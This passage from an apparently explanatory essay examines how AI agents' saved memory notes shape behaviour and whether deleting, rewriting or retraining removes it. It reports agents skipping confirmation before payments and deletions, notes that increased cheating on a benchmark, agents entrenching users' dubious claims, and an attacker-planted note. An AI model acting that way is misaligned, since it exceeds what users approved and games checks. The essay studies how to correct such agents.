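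A second experiment tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, and replaced the judge with a numerical measure of how far each answer's meaning was from the control's. This time the memories were 50 ordinary technical questions and answers unrelated to being decisive. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. These ratios don't show that the decisive style survived, because adding irrelevant text can also change an answer and the measure records only the size of the change. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of memory from that of any change in context. Clearing the memories as well would have given the model exactly the same input as the control, and so the same behaviour apart from chance.

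### A session that is still running

Deleting a note from the store doesn't remove it from a session that has already loaded it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tested several ways of making an agent forget in the middle of a session, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the user had a preference that ruled out a certain provider, then revoked that preference. The agent then had to choose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. The test had 30 such episodes, each run with the options in both orders. The paper labels its methods B0 to B9, and the table covers the ones included in the paper's main results for this test.

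| Label | What the researchers did | Agent avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Nothing | 100% |
| B1 | Deleted the stored memory and left the session running | 100% |
| B2 | Told the agent to forget the preference | 100% |
| B3 | Removed the original message but kept summaries and plans based on it | 80% |
| B6 | Removed known wording from the transcript and rebuilt the session from it | 100% |
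| B5 | Restarted the session without the preference | 32% |
| B7 | Went back to just before the preference appeared and replayed the rest without it | 32% |

The agent never stated the revoked preference under any of these methods, including doing nothing, so a test that only searched its answers for the preference would have passed them all.

In the restarted session, which serves as the baseline, an agent that had never seen the preference still avoided the provider 32 percent of the time. Avoidance was 100 percent under B0, B1, B2 and B6, so the preference accounts for 68 percentage points of it. Replaying the session (B7) eliminated this effect, but removing only the original message (B3) reduced it by less than a third.

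The agent's own summaries were an important way for the value to return. When the researchers added the provider's name to the list of wording to delete, B6 fell to 35 percent, close to the baseline, because it also cleaned the summaries. B3 stayed at 80 percent. A user would rarely know in advance every phrase a model might use to express a preference.

The remaining labels belong to other tests, which looked for leaked information. B4 removed the original and everything derived from it but regenerated nothing. The agent leaked nothing, but it acted differently from an agent that had never seen the information, because it had lost summaries and plans it should have kept. B8 blocked the information from certain tool inputs without cleaning the session, and the agent still revealed it in ordinary text. B9 added replay to B8 and stopped the leaks.

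Yao and colleagues also tried to cut the deleted words out of the model's cache, which holds intermediate results for text it has already processed. The agent still revealed the information in 13 to 93 percent of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. The model had used the deleted words to compute its results for later text, so those results still carried the information.

Replay avoids this by recomputing everything from the point where the information came in. If a session has $T$ steps and the information appeared at step $\tau$, replay takes $T - \tau + 1$ steps. For a remark at step 31 of a 40-step session, that is 10 steps instead of the 40 that a restart needs. However, replay keeps the user's later messages as they were, even though the user might have written something different if the agent had gone on asking for confirmation.

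Someone who deletes notes in Claude Code should start a new session afterward and also delete any summary that the old session wrote into the notes.

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether compaction resets persona drift, a change in how a model talks during long work. For example, a model might say in a fresh chat that it has no favourite programming language, but answer "Python" after hours of coding. The researchers collected 57 real sessions containing 169 compactions. At many points they copied the session, asked the copy such questions and then discarded it, so the original was undisturbed. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant style.

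On average, compaction changed the drift by 0.03 points, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had decided in advance to count as no change. But the average drift was only 0.165 points, so a fall of almost half would also have counted as no change. The size of the drift also depended on the judge, and the averages from five judges differed in direction. The result is evidence against a reliable, complete reset, but only weak evidence against a partial one.

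This drift also differs from a surviving copy of a note because no particular message caused it. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions shifted the models' style by a similar amount. A compacted summary may sustain the drift just because it is about coding work. A scripted exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly all models. It reminded the model that it has no preferences and showed it a short answer.

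Compaction can therefore drop an instruction that restrained the agent, as happened with the inbox deletions described earlier, and still leave an unwanted change in place.

### When logs become training data

In every case so far, the weights have stayed the same. But if a developer trains the next version of the model on logs of the agent's work, the content of a note can enter the weights. If the logs record the unchecked payment as a success, training on them makes similar actions more likely, and the new model may skip confirmation even without a note instructing it to.

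Training on logs raises the baseline $b$. Deleting the notes would stop nearly all of Sonnet 4.6's skipped confirmations only because its baseline is low. Suppose, for illustration, that training raised that baseline to 30 percent and left the rate with notes at 81 percent. Deletion would then remove only 63 percent of the behaviour. The rewrite rate could also rise, because the new model might be quicker to record the habit as a rule.

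Tallam distinguishes changing an instruction from changing what interprets it. Anyone can read and restore a self-description, but a change in the weights shows up only in behaviour. A trace in the weights still fits the definition of residue, because it comes from the old note and influences the agent. But it is present in every session, whatever the store contains, and the user has no file to delete.

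Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested a version of this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on records of tool use. Cleaning the store stopped the agent from using outdated stored items but barely affected the adapter, whose score for suppressing the deleted material rose only from 8.7 to 12.5 percent. Retraining only the adapter raised that score to 85.7 percent, but 83 percent of the agent's actions still relied on outdated items in the store. The material concerned tool use, so the size of the effect may differ for values.

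Ordinary tests can fail to distinguish these two sources. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, study models that keep facts in a database so that developers can delete them. They point out that existing tests only count correct answers after a deletion. That count is the same whether the answers come from the weights or from another route.

### Telling a surviving copy from a new note

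Yao and colleagues count forgetting as successful if the agent behaves like a twin that never saw the deleted item. A twin can also help to separate residue from regeneration:

1. Build a second agent with the same weights, harness and instructions. Give it a store without the note or anything derived from it, and clean versions of the work files.
2. Switch off writing in both agents and give them the same tasks. If the original shows more of the behaviour, the difference comes from residue.
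3. Switch writing on in the clean agent and let it work with the same users. If the behaviour increases over time, the increase comes from regeneration.

The timing differs because a surviving copy acts from the first session in which the harness loads it, whereas a new note takes time to appear. Let $\ell$ be the share of sessions in which the harness loads a surviving copy, and let $p_t$ be the chance that the agent has rewritten the note after $t$ sessions. If the two are independent, the expected rate of the behaviour is

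$$b + (r-b)\,\big[\ell + (1-\ell)\,p_t\big]$$

The table combines two earlier invented examples. The agent skips confirmation in 10 percent of tasks without the note and 70 percent with it. A surviving summary loads in one in three sessions. The rewrite rate is 5 percent and the loss rate is 1 percent.

| Sessions since deletion | Residue only | Regeneration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
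| 10 | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| 50 | 30% | 58% | 62% |

A user who checked only after ten sessions would find 30 percent in one case and 33 percent in the other, and could not tell them apart. The first few sessions are the most informative, because the model has barely begun to regenerate the value. Even then, detecting a small difference takes many tasks.

Timing can mislead, however. If the surviving copy mentions payments and the agent handles payments once a month, the harness may not load it for weeks. A copy can also lead the agent to write a new note, which looks like regeneration because the store did not contain the rule until then. The cautious rule of Ameur and colleagues settles such cases if the harness recorded each context. If anything in the context came from the deleted note when the agent wrote the new one, the new note counts as residue. Otherwise, its content must have come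 from the weights or from something independent of the old note, such as a new remark by the user.

If the new note repeats an odd phrase or an old mistake from the deleted one, it was probably copied from a surviving version. Identical wording isn't proof, because the same model may write the same sentence in response to a similar remark, so it helps to check how often the clean agent writes that sentence too. A developer who plans ahead can put a random string in the note before deleting it, and if the string reappears, a copy survived.

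Failing to find a deleted string in memory is weak evidence that no trace of the information remains. In one experiment by Ameur and colleagues, a small model's memories still mentioned the topics of 22 of 35 deleted secrets but contained the exact secret for only 14. A search for the exact secrets would have missed the other 8.

Comparing the agent with its twin does not reveal traces of the value in the weights, because both run on the same model. If the developer has trained that model on the agent's logs, the comparison needs a model without that training, also with a clean store. The previous version is the obvious choice, but it usually differs from the new one in many other ways. Repeating the training without those logs would give a cleaner comparison, but it takes far more computation than deleting a note.

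## Which corrections last longer than deletion?

Deleting a note once does not change what led the agent to write it. In the two-state model, deletion sets $p_t$, the chance that the note is present, to zero, but $p_t$ then returns to the same long-run level, which depends on the rewrite rate $h$ and the loss rate $d$. A correction therefore lasts longer than deletion only if it changes $h$, $d$, the baseline $b$ or the rate $r$ when the note is present, or if it stops the action in some other way.

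| Correction | What it changes | Who can usually make it | How the behaviour can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the note once | Only the starting value of $p_t$ | User | The agent writes the note again |
| Review and delete regularly | Raises $d$ | User | The agent rewrites the note between reviews |
| Narrow the note or mark it withdrawn | Lowers $h$ while the new text survives | User | The store loses the new text, or the agent ignores it |
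| Tell the agent to distrust its notes | Lowers $r$ | User or developer | The instruction drops out of the context |
| Instruct or filter the agent as it writes | Lowers $h$ | Developer, sometimes user | The agent words the rule differently |
| Retrain or replace the model | Can change $b$, $r$ and $h$ | Model developer | Notes or later training restore it |
| Block the action with a script | Nothing in the agent | User or developer | The agent acts in a way the script does not cover |

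### Correcting a claim the agent has saved

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of several corrections. It examines what happens when an agent accepts a user's questionable claim and writes it down. In one case, a user insists that discarding belongings is never right and promotes a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent notes this preference. In a later chat, the agent is asked for a decluttering guide for clients, with no mention of the method, and it tells the clients to catalogue every item.

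The benchmark has 1,600 such tasks, which the researchers ran with sixteen models on two open-source harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After a five-turn chat, the harness clears everything except the notes and opens a new chat with three neutral questions. A second model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on four measures, such as whether the answer sides with the claim or treats it as fact. The failure rate is the share of runs in which at least one answer scores 3 or more on a measure, averaged over the four measures. Across all models, the rate was 68.1 percent when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6 percent when it had not.

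The researchers tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. In a spoken retraction, the user takes the claim back in conversation. In memory editing, the user asks the agent to correct or delete the note. In global downgrading, the user tells the agent to treat every note as unverified. Each correction took two turns. The table gives the failure rates for later questions in the same domain as the claim.

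| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| Spoken retraction | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| Memory editing | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Global downgrading | 27.8% | 29.4% |

The spoken retraction probably had the least effect because only notes carry over to the later chat. A user's change of mind doesn't affect that chat unless the agent also changes its notes.

These differences are small, but the corrections had few failures to remove. Mao and colleagues compare the results with a "session-only reference", the failure rate in runs where the agent saved nothing about the claim. It was 30.0 percent for Hermes-Agent and 32.6 percent for OpenClaw. The later chat in such a run has no access to the claim, so its failures must come from the model, the questions or mistakes by the judge. Some of the questions favor the claim. For example, after one user dismisses traction control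 as a feature for lazy riders, the later chat includes a request for motorcycles suited to "pure, unassisted riding". A model may give the answer this user would like even without access to the claim.

The reference therefore shows that notes do not explain some of the failures, although it would be wrong to attribute all of those failures to the weights. It covers every task, including those whose later questions are in another domain, so it should be compared with MiniMax-M3's overall failure rate of 35.3 percent on Hermes-Agent, not with the 36.3 percent in the table. Removing the effect of every saved claim would lower the overall rate by about 5 points and leave roughly 85 percent of the failures.

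This estimate assumes that the runs with and without a saved claim were otherwise alike, but the agents chose what to save. Across all the models, runs with a saved claim failed 32.5 points more often than runs without one. The gap shrinks to 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task, and to 25.3 when comparing runs of the same model on the same harness. Evidently, agents both save the claim more often and fail more often on some tasks and with some models, so the true baseline for the runs with a saved claim is probably somewhat above the reference.

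MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in only 22.8 percent of its runs on Hermes-Agent. Together with the other two rates, this implies that it failed in about 53 percent of the runs with a saved claim. A saved claim therefore had a large effect on the run, but barely changed the average over all runs.

Memory editing lowered the overall rate from 35.3 to 29.9 percent, about as much as removing every note could have. But 75.2 percent of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. Deleting the other quarter would by itself have lowered the rate by little more than 1 percentage point, so most of the improvement did not come from deletion. The agent may have kept the claims and added that the user no longer held them, or the request may have led it to write notes that made it more careful in general.

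Global downgrading went further, with overall failure rates below those in runs that saved nothing. Weighting the two kinds of question by their share of the tasks gives rates of about 27.5 percent on Hermes-Agent and 28.7 percent on OpenClaw, which are 2.5 and 3.9 points lower. Unless chance explains these gaps, the instruction also prevented some failures that no saved claim had caused. It changes how the model responds to the saved text without changing the text, as does the instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules, which reduced harmful code in the experiment by Shao and colleagues.

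The benchmark included only one chat after each correction, so it measures how well a correction works at first. How long a correction lasts has to be inferred from what it changed.

### Making the agent less likely to write the note

Mao and colleagues also intervened before the agent saved anything. A weak warning against saving the claim had little effect. A strong instruction reduced the share of runs in which MiniMax-M3 saved it from 22.8 to 14.2 percent on Hermes-Agent and from 23.6 to 13.9 percent on OpenClaw. Overall failure fell to 29.3 percent on Hermes-Agent and 29.9 percent on OpenClaw. In the notes it still wrote, the agent was also less likely to give the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording a passing opinion as a settled preference.

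One instruction given when the model writes a note thus did about as much as two turns of editing later. An instruction that stays in the harness also lowers the rewrite rate, because it applies to every later session, including those in which a user repeats the remark that prompted a deleted note. The failure rates don't include this benefit.

Cutting $h$ by two fifths is not enough to keep the note out of most sessions, though. With the earlier invented rates of $h = 0.05$ and $d = 0.01$, an instruction that cut $h$ to 0.03 would lower the chance that the note is back after 10 sessions from 38 to 25 percent, and after 50 sessions from 80 to 65 percent. The long-run share of sessions with the note would fall only from 83 to 75 percent, because an agent that rarely loses a note doesn't need to write it often. To keep the note out of nine sessions in ten, $h$ would have to fall to about 0.001,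 a reduction of 98 percent.

Regular deletion can lower the long-run share more than a moderately effective instruction does. If the user reviews the notes about once every 20 sessions and deletes the rule whenever it has returned, the loss rate rises to about 0.06 and the long-run share drops to 45 percent. Adding the instruction lowers the share to a third. The share starts to climb back as soon as the user stops the reviews.

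A filter can block a deleted note from being saved again. In *AfterDeleteBench*, the system keeps a fingerprint of the deleted item, a code computed from its exact text with a secret key, and checks every proposed note against it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the item, so this method suits door codes and account numbers. But it only catches exact copies, and even a changed capital letter or an extra space gets a note through. A filter for "don't ask for confirmation" would also miss "this user values speed over check-ins", which would likewise lead the agent to make a payment without asking.

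### Replacing the note instead of deleting it

After a user deletes a rule, the agent may write it again. The user can instead replace the rule with a corrected version. In the running example, the user could restore the condition that the agent dropped, with something like "skip confirmation when deleting stale files, but ask before payments and anything else that affects other people."

Narrowing the note should last longer than deleting it because the user has less reason to repeat the remark. After a deletion, the agent goes back to asking the questions that the user objected to, but with the narrower note it doesn't ask about stale files. In the formula for the rewrite rate, the edit lowers $f$, the share of sessions with a triggering situation. None of the experiments covered here followed an agent for long enough to test this prediction, which would fail if the user also disliked being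 asked about payments.

The edit also depends on the agent applying the condition, which a model may fail to do even when the condition is clear. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo et al., 2026) tested this with a system that records each belief about a user in four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations in which it applies, and its status. In ten test cases, the user had a preference that applied only when they were with a partner, and the question was about the user alone. Qwen3.5-397B answered all ten correctly with these records, compared with seven when the notes were plain text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only two correctly with the same kind of record.

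Sometimes a user wants to withdraw a preference without replacing it. Lu and colleagues mark such a record "retracted" and keep it. In their example, a user asked the assistant to forget a love of modernist architecture and later wanted inspiration for a renovation. Three of the four possible answers appealed to the old preference, each in different words. The agent found the retracted record, recognised all three paraphrases and chose the fourth answer. Lu and colleagues argue that the agent could not have recognised the paraphrases if the preference had been missing from its memory.

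*Fortunate Recall* (2026) states a related theorem about stores that can only mark a statement as present or absent, and whose searches treat all present statements alike. After a user withdraws a preference, a search should leave it out for "what does the user want now?" and return it for "what has the user withdrawn?" Such a store returns the preference for both questions or for neither, so it must get one of them wrong. Adding a third state, retained but inactive, solves the problem.

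The architecture case is weaker support than it first appears, because the test offered the agent ready-made answers that mentioned the preference. An agent writing its own answer from an empty store would have had no reason to mention it. The argument applies better to the notes the agent writes next. When the same user later admires a glass tower, an agent with an empty store may conclude that the user loves modernist architecture and save this as a new preference, while an agent with the retracted record can recognise that it is about to restore an old one.

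The record also helps because an agent can rebuild a deleted preference from indirect evidence unless it has an instruction not to. In *MemCut* (2026), 85 to 99 percent of the facts about users were still recoverable after someone deleted the conversation that disclosed them, because other conversations contained enough clues.

However, an agent may ignore the record. Lu and colleagues also ran ten controlled tests of withdrawn preferences. The system marked the withdrawal correctly every time, but Qwen3.5-397B gave the right answer in only one of the ten tests and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in two. When a new preference had replaced the old one, both agents were right in nine of ten. Ten tests is a small sample, but the difference is large. This is probably because a new preference gives the agent something to act on, while a withdrawal only describes what to avoid and puts the unwanted idea back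 into the context. If so, in the running example, "ask before every payment" would be a better note than "the user has withdrawn the rule about not asking."

A replacement works only while its text remains in the store. Suppose a new record prevents all rewriting while it is there, but has a 1 percent chance of being lost each session. With $h = 0.05$ after the loss, the agent has a 26 percent chance of writing the old rule again within 50 sessions, compared with 92 percent after a plain deletion. Both figures would be higher for an agent that often ignores the record. HabitusMem rewrites its records for each request from a selected part of the raw conversations, so it can miss a correction when the history is long. On one benchmark, it reads only the first 32,000 characters, so a withdrawal that came later would have no effect.

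An agent that remembers an outdated preference can do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (2026) reports a test in which users reversed their earlier preferences. After a full reversal, an agent whose memory only added new entries succeeded in 13.8 percent of cases, compared with 83.7 percent for an agent without memory. Checking new preferences and explicitly revoking the old ones raised success to 91 percent over the whole test, which was not statistically different from the result without memory.

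Other systems rank unused notes lower in searches, so the harness loads them less often. Ding and colleagues point out that the right query will still bring back a low-ranked note. A rule about confirmation that has gone unused for months could therefore return with the first request that mentions confirmation.

Keeping a withdrawn note conflicts with deleting it for privacy. Xie and colleagues' tests try to extract information through methods that include role play and yes-or-no guesses, and a record that names the withdrawn preference would probably reveal it. As a compromise, HabitusMem's training data include a record that names only the topic, such as architecture, and tells the agent not to use the preference. But in the renovation case, the agent relied on a second record that named the preference in full. A user who wants a home address gone should have it deleted everywhere, but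 one who wants an agent to stop acting on a rule may be better off keeping some record of it.

### Changing the weights as well

Changing the notes is not enough if the model's weights already contain what the user wants removed. Wang and colleagues introduced the term "backflow" for facts that a model restates and stores again after a deletion, and they developed a procedure that changes both the notes and the weights.

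The first part cleans the memory. It puts the deleted items on a block list, which every search consults. It then follows recorded links from those items to summaries, reflections and other derived entries, removes the ones that rested only on deleted items, and keeps those with other support. The second part retrains the model. Let $D_F$ be the questions to forget and $D_R$ the questions to retain. Training minimises

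$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,T^2\;\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers $y$ to the questions $x$ that the model should retain. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far the trained model's output is from $p_0$, the output of a model with random weights. Training reduces this divergence on the questions to forget, so the model learns to be unsure about them instead of confidently wrong. $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and $T$ is a temperature that smooths the outputs being compared. The memory part comes first so that the deleted items are no longer in the context during training.

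In an ablation test, the researchers tried each half of the procedure alone on the medical agent that had to forget 100 exam questions. The last column shows how well an attacker could tell from the model's errors whether it had trained on a question. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What changed | Accuracy on questions to forget | Accuracy on other questions | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
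| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Changing the weights alone produced 15.0 of the 16.3 points of forgetting. Cleaning the memory as well added 1.3 points, within the variation between repeated runs, though it had a clearer effect on the attacker's score. This split depends on the material tested, since a medical model can answer many exam questions without notes. If the material were a random string that existed only in the notes, deleting every copy would account for all the forgetting.

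Lin and colleagues tested three other ways of removing knowledge from a model's weights. Their benchmark has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and the models had to forget ten of those authors. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. On Qwen3 8B, the strongest method lowered the score for the ten from 43.6 to 16.8, but it also lowered the score for all the other authors from 43.4 to 19.1, so most of the drop looks like general damage rather than forgetting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gentlest method barely changed the score for the other authors, but it lowered the score for the ten only from 49.8 to 47.9.

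When the researchers gave the damaged Qwen model a memory store, its score for the forgotten authors rose again, from 16.8 to 30.1, and it reached 36.9 when the model also had a search tool. The method that had seemed to make Qwen forget the most ranked last for forgetting once the complete agents were tested. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that training removed. But they also state that the store contained no record of the forgotten authors, so it cannot have supplied the missing facts. The notes on other authors may have helped the model write fuller answers in the expected style, which would share more words with the correct ones. The experiment is better evidence that testing the model alone can mislead than that memory restored the missing facts.

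### From facts to values

These studies concern facts, and values probably behave differently. An agent that has lost a fact can say it doesn't know, but one that has lost a value still has to act. When a payment is due, for example, it either asks first or doesn't. Training it towards the output of a random model would make it bad at payments without making it careful. To remove an agent's readiness to skip checks, a developer has to train another disposition in its place, such as asking before irreversible actions, and then decide how often the agent should ask.

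Developers can also test for a fact with a fairly definite set of questions. But a disposition such as skipping confirmation can show up in payments, medical appointments, file deletions and tasks that nobody has thought of, so they can never test every situation that matters. If the model rarely skips confirmation on the tested tasks, the disposition might be gone, or the model might only have learned to behave well on similar tasks.

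An agent can relearn a value from new experience more easily than it can relearn an arbitrary fact. It won't rediscover a deleted door code through ordinary work, but it can learn again to act without asking, either because rushing often works in the short run or because users often dislike questions. Facts that follow from general knowledge, such as many exam answers, fall in between. The results on facts therefore probably underestimate how readily a value returns after deletion, and they provide little evidence about whether the effects of retraining would last.

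The best evidence here on dispositions and weights comes from comparing generations of models. Mao and colleagues tested the newest model and its predecessors from each of four model families on the same tasks.

| | Older models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Failure without a saved claim | 47.3% | 16.8% |
| Failure with a saved claim | 75.9% | 40.8% |
| Share of runs that saved the claim | 18 to 62% | 10 to 30% |

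The new weights improved $b$, $r$ and how readily the model writes the note. The newest models failed less often with a saved claim than the older ones did without one. No correction to MiniMax-M3's notes had nearly as large an effect. On Hermes-Agent, the overall failure rate fell from 70.8 percent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 percent with GPT-6 Sol. GLM, a Chinese model family, was an exception, and its failure rate on OpenClaw rose slightly, from 20.7 to 22.4 percent.

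A new generation of models differs from the last in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that a developer could remove a single value this way. No one followed the newest models through months of work to see whether the old habit returned, but the figures show how it could. One saved claim raised the newest models' failure rate from 16.8 to 40.8 percent, close to the 47.3 percent of their predecessors without notes. Notes can therefore undo much of an improvement in the weights.

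### What users and developers can reach

Three parties can correct an agent. A user can usually read, edit and delete the notes. The harness developer can also change the instructions for writing notes, the filters, and the rules for loading notes. Only the model's developer can change the weights, unless they are public, in which case anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model.

Users can often change more than the notes by choosing another model, which replaces the weights, or another harness. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the choice of harness made a large difference, but no harness was safer for every model. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6 percent of runs on Hermes-Agent and 20.7 percent on OpenClaw, while MiniMax-M2.7 failed in 37.5 percent on Hermes-Agent and 76.2 percent on OpenClaw. A user would therefore have to test the specific combination of model and harness.

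How long a correction lasts also depends on the agent's default settings. In Hermes-Agent, a background process rewrites the user's profile and the agent's memory unless someone turns it off, so a line the user corrects may not stay as written. OpenClaw keeps its memory in text files by default, but it saves reusable procedures only if the user turns on a plugin. With the plugin off, there is one fewer place where a deleted rule could return.

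How users phrase a remark also affects whether the agent saves it. Agents on OpenClaw saved the same claim in 77 percent of runs when the user presented it as a procedure for future tasks and in 7 percent when the user presented it as an opinion. On Hermes-Agent, the figures were 57 and 23 percent. Saying "no need to ask about this file" instead of "from now on, don't ask" therefore probably makes the agent less likely to save a lasting rule that the user later has to delete.

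For the few actions that must never happen unchecked, users of Claude Code can write a hook, a script that runs regardless of what the model decides. A hook that blocks every payment until a person approves it would have prevented the $1.2 million transfer even with the harmful note in place. It wouldn't change the agent's disposition, which could still lead the agent to cancel an appointment or overwrite a file without asking. But the hook would keep working after the notes or the model changed.

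### The costs of each correction

Emptying the store is the simplest correction, but it also removes everything useful in it. Wang and colleagues' medical agent answered 88 percent of questions correctly on one exam benchmark with its memory and 78 percent without it. The loss was larger in tests by Lu and colleagues, in which agents ordered deliveries and booked travel for users whose wishes appeared only in past conversations. Qwen3.5-397B scored an average of 0.09 out of 1 with no memory and 0.33 with HabitusMem. Even an agent with good values can't complete an order without knowing the customer's address and usual brand of dog food.

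Memory does not always help. On general knowledge questions, the same model scored 64 percent without memory and 52 percent with the user's whole history, apparently because the history distracted it. For such work, a user loses nothing by clearing the memory. When the notes are useful, deleting or rewriting single lines keeps more of the useful content, but the user has to find the right lines and may miss some.

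Telling an agent to distrust all its notes has a less visible drawback, because the instruction applies not only to a false claim about decluttering but also to a true note about an allergy and to notes that restrain a bad tendency in the model's weights. Mao and colleagues measured how much the instruction reduced failures but not how much it reduced useful personalisation, and they recommend that later work track both.

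Retraining carries the greatest risk of side effects. Besides the losses Lin and colleagues found, Wang and colleagues report that one established method for forgetting reduced their model's accuracy on other medical questions to 42 percent. Their own procedure avoided such damage, but it requires lists of what to forget and what to retain, as well as a training run.

A change to the weights also affects every user of the model. One person may want an agent that never asks about stale files, and another may want to approve each deletion. Both preferences are reasonable and belong in notes. Retraining suits a tendency that no user would want, such as treating permission for one chore as permission for everything. Correcting that tendency would lower the rewrite rate for all the harmful rules that arise from it, including rules that nobody has yet found in an agent's notes.

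## Where, then, is the value located?

A correction that works does not by itself show where the value was. In the running example, the agent starts asking for confirmation again after the user deletes the note about it, but a hook that blocks payments would also have prevented the transfer, and a different model might have too. A value here is a disposition to act in certain ways, so locating it means finding the part of the agent that makes it act that way. There is a case for the weights, the notes, and the agent as a whole, and also for the view that the question has no general answer.

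### The weights or the notes

The case for locating the value in the weights is that a note affects behavior only through the model's response to it, and training has already fixed that response. On ImpossibleBench, counting all runs, notes more than doubled Opus 4.8's cheating but hardly changed Fable 5's. The weights also influence what the agent writes in its notes.

However, this argument would apply to too many values. Sonnet 4.6 would presumably also follow a note that told it to ask before every action. If being ready to follow a note were enough to have the value it describes, the weights would contain recklessness, caution and every other value that some text could bring about. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever acted unsafely, so its weights contain a readiness to adopt the rule, which is different from already acting on it.

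Suppose that a thousand users have agents with the same weights, and only one of these agents skips confirmation. Since the weights are the same, the agent's notes explain the difference. But if a researcher gives those notes to ten different models and only some of them start skipping confirmation, the explanation is the weights. Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. A user usually compares an agent with the same agent last week and so attributes the change to the notes, while a model developer compares models on the same material and attributes the difference to the weights.

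The claim that the value is in a note also assumes that the agent responds to what the note says. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, using four systems whose agents store experience while their weights stay fixed. The agents stored some experience as raw, step-by-step records of earlier attempts and some as condensed general lessons. On most tasks, agents did much worse when the researchers removed the raw records or replaced them with irrelevant ones, so the agents were evidently using those records.

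In a system that stored only lessons, removing them lowered the agent's success on all four groups of website tasks. But when the researchers garbled the lessons, swapped them for unrelated advice or replaced them with strings of symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. The agent may only have benefited from having a block of text in that position, although a deletion test alone would have suggested that it relied on the lessons' content.

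Notes about users seem to work differently. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, notes from requests for kindness and notes from requests for rigour pushed the models' judgements in opposite directions, which the presence of text alone can't explain. A short rule about what the user wants is also easier to apply than a vague lesson about navigating websites, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues give vagueness as one reason agents ignored the lessons. Still, a careful deletion test needs a condition in which filler text of the same length replaces the notes.

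### Otto's notebook

The third position treats the model and its notes as one system. Its best-known defence, *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), predates language models. It describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. To visit an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry plays the same role as Inga's memory.

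Clark and Chalmers then imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook says the museum is on 51st Street, so he walks there. Since the two men differ only in their notebooks, they conclude that the belief is not simply in the head. Anyone can actually carry out this thought experiment with AI agents by running the same weights with two sets of notes.

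It would be a mistake to read this as an argument that the belief is in the notebook. A notebook that nobody reads guides no one to a museum. Clark and Chalmers regard Otto himself as a system made up of a person and his external resources, and they list four features that make the case convincing:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
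3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider the last condition debatable, since people may acquire beliefs in other ways. An agent's notes differ in which conditions they meet. In Claude Code, the first lines of the memory index meet the first two, because the harness loads them into every session. A longer file that Claude rarely opens might not. Whether a note meets the third depends on the model. Sonnet 4.6 usually acted on its notes about confirmation and Fable 5 seldom did, so a similar note could be part of one agent's values and just text to the other. A line an attacker planted would fail the fourth condition, even if the agent followed it every day.

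Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto can have a belief stored in his notebook even though someone could easily take the notebook away. A surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and that possibility doesn't show she lacks the belief. What matters is that the information is there when Otto needs it. This argument works for an agent whose harness reliably loads its notes, but less well for one whose notes are loaded only when a search happens to find them.

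Gertler argues in *The Narrow Mind* that Otto's notebook affects where he walks only by giving him a conscious belief about the address. If he misread 51st as 53rd, he would walk to 53rd Street whatever the notebook contained. Once we know what he is thinking at that moment, the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of where he walks. So the notebook is a cause of his thoughts, as the pavement is a cause of his arrival, and neither is part of his mind.

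However, this argument applies equally to Inga's stored memory, which also affects her walk only through what she recalls. Gertler accepts this. In the published version, *Overextending the mind?* (2007), she agrees that the notebook resembles ordinary stored beliefs, and concludes that the mind includes neither because it consists only of current thoughts and experiences. If the argument shows that an agent's value isn't in its notes, it also shows that the value isn't in the weights, because weights too affect an action only through what the model computes during a session. The agent would then have no values between sessions. Her view may be reasonable for minds, but it doesn't fit values defined as dispositions, which exist even when nothing is triggering them.

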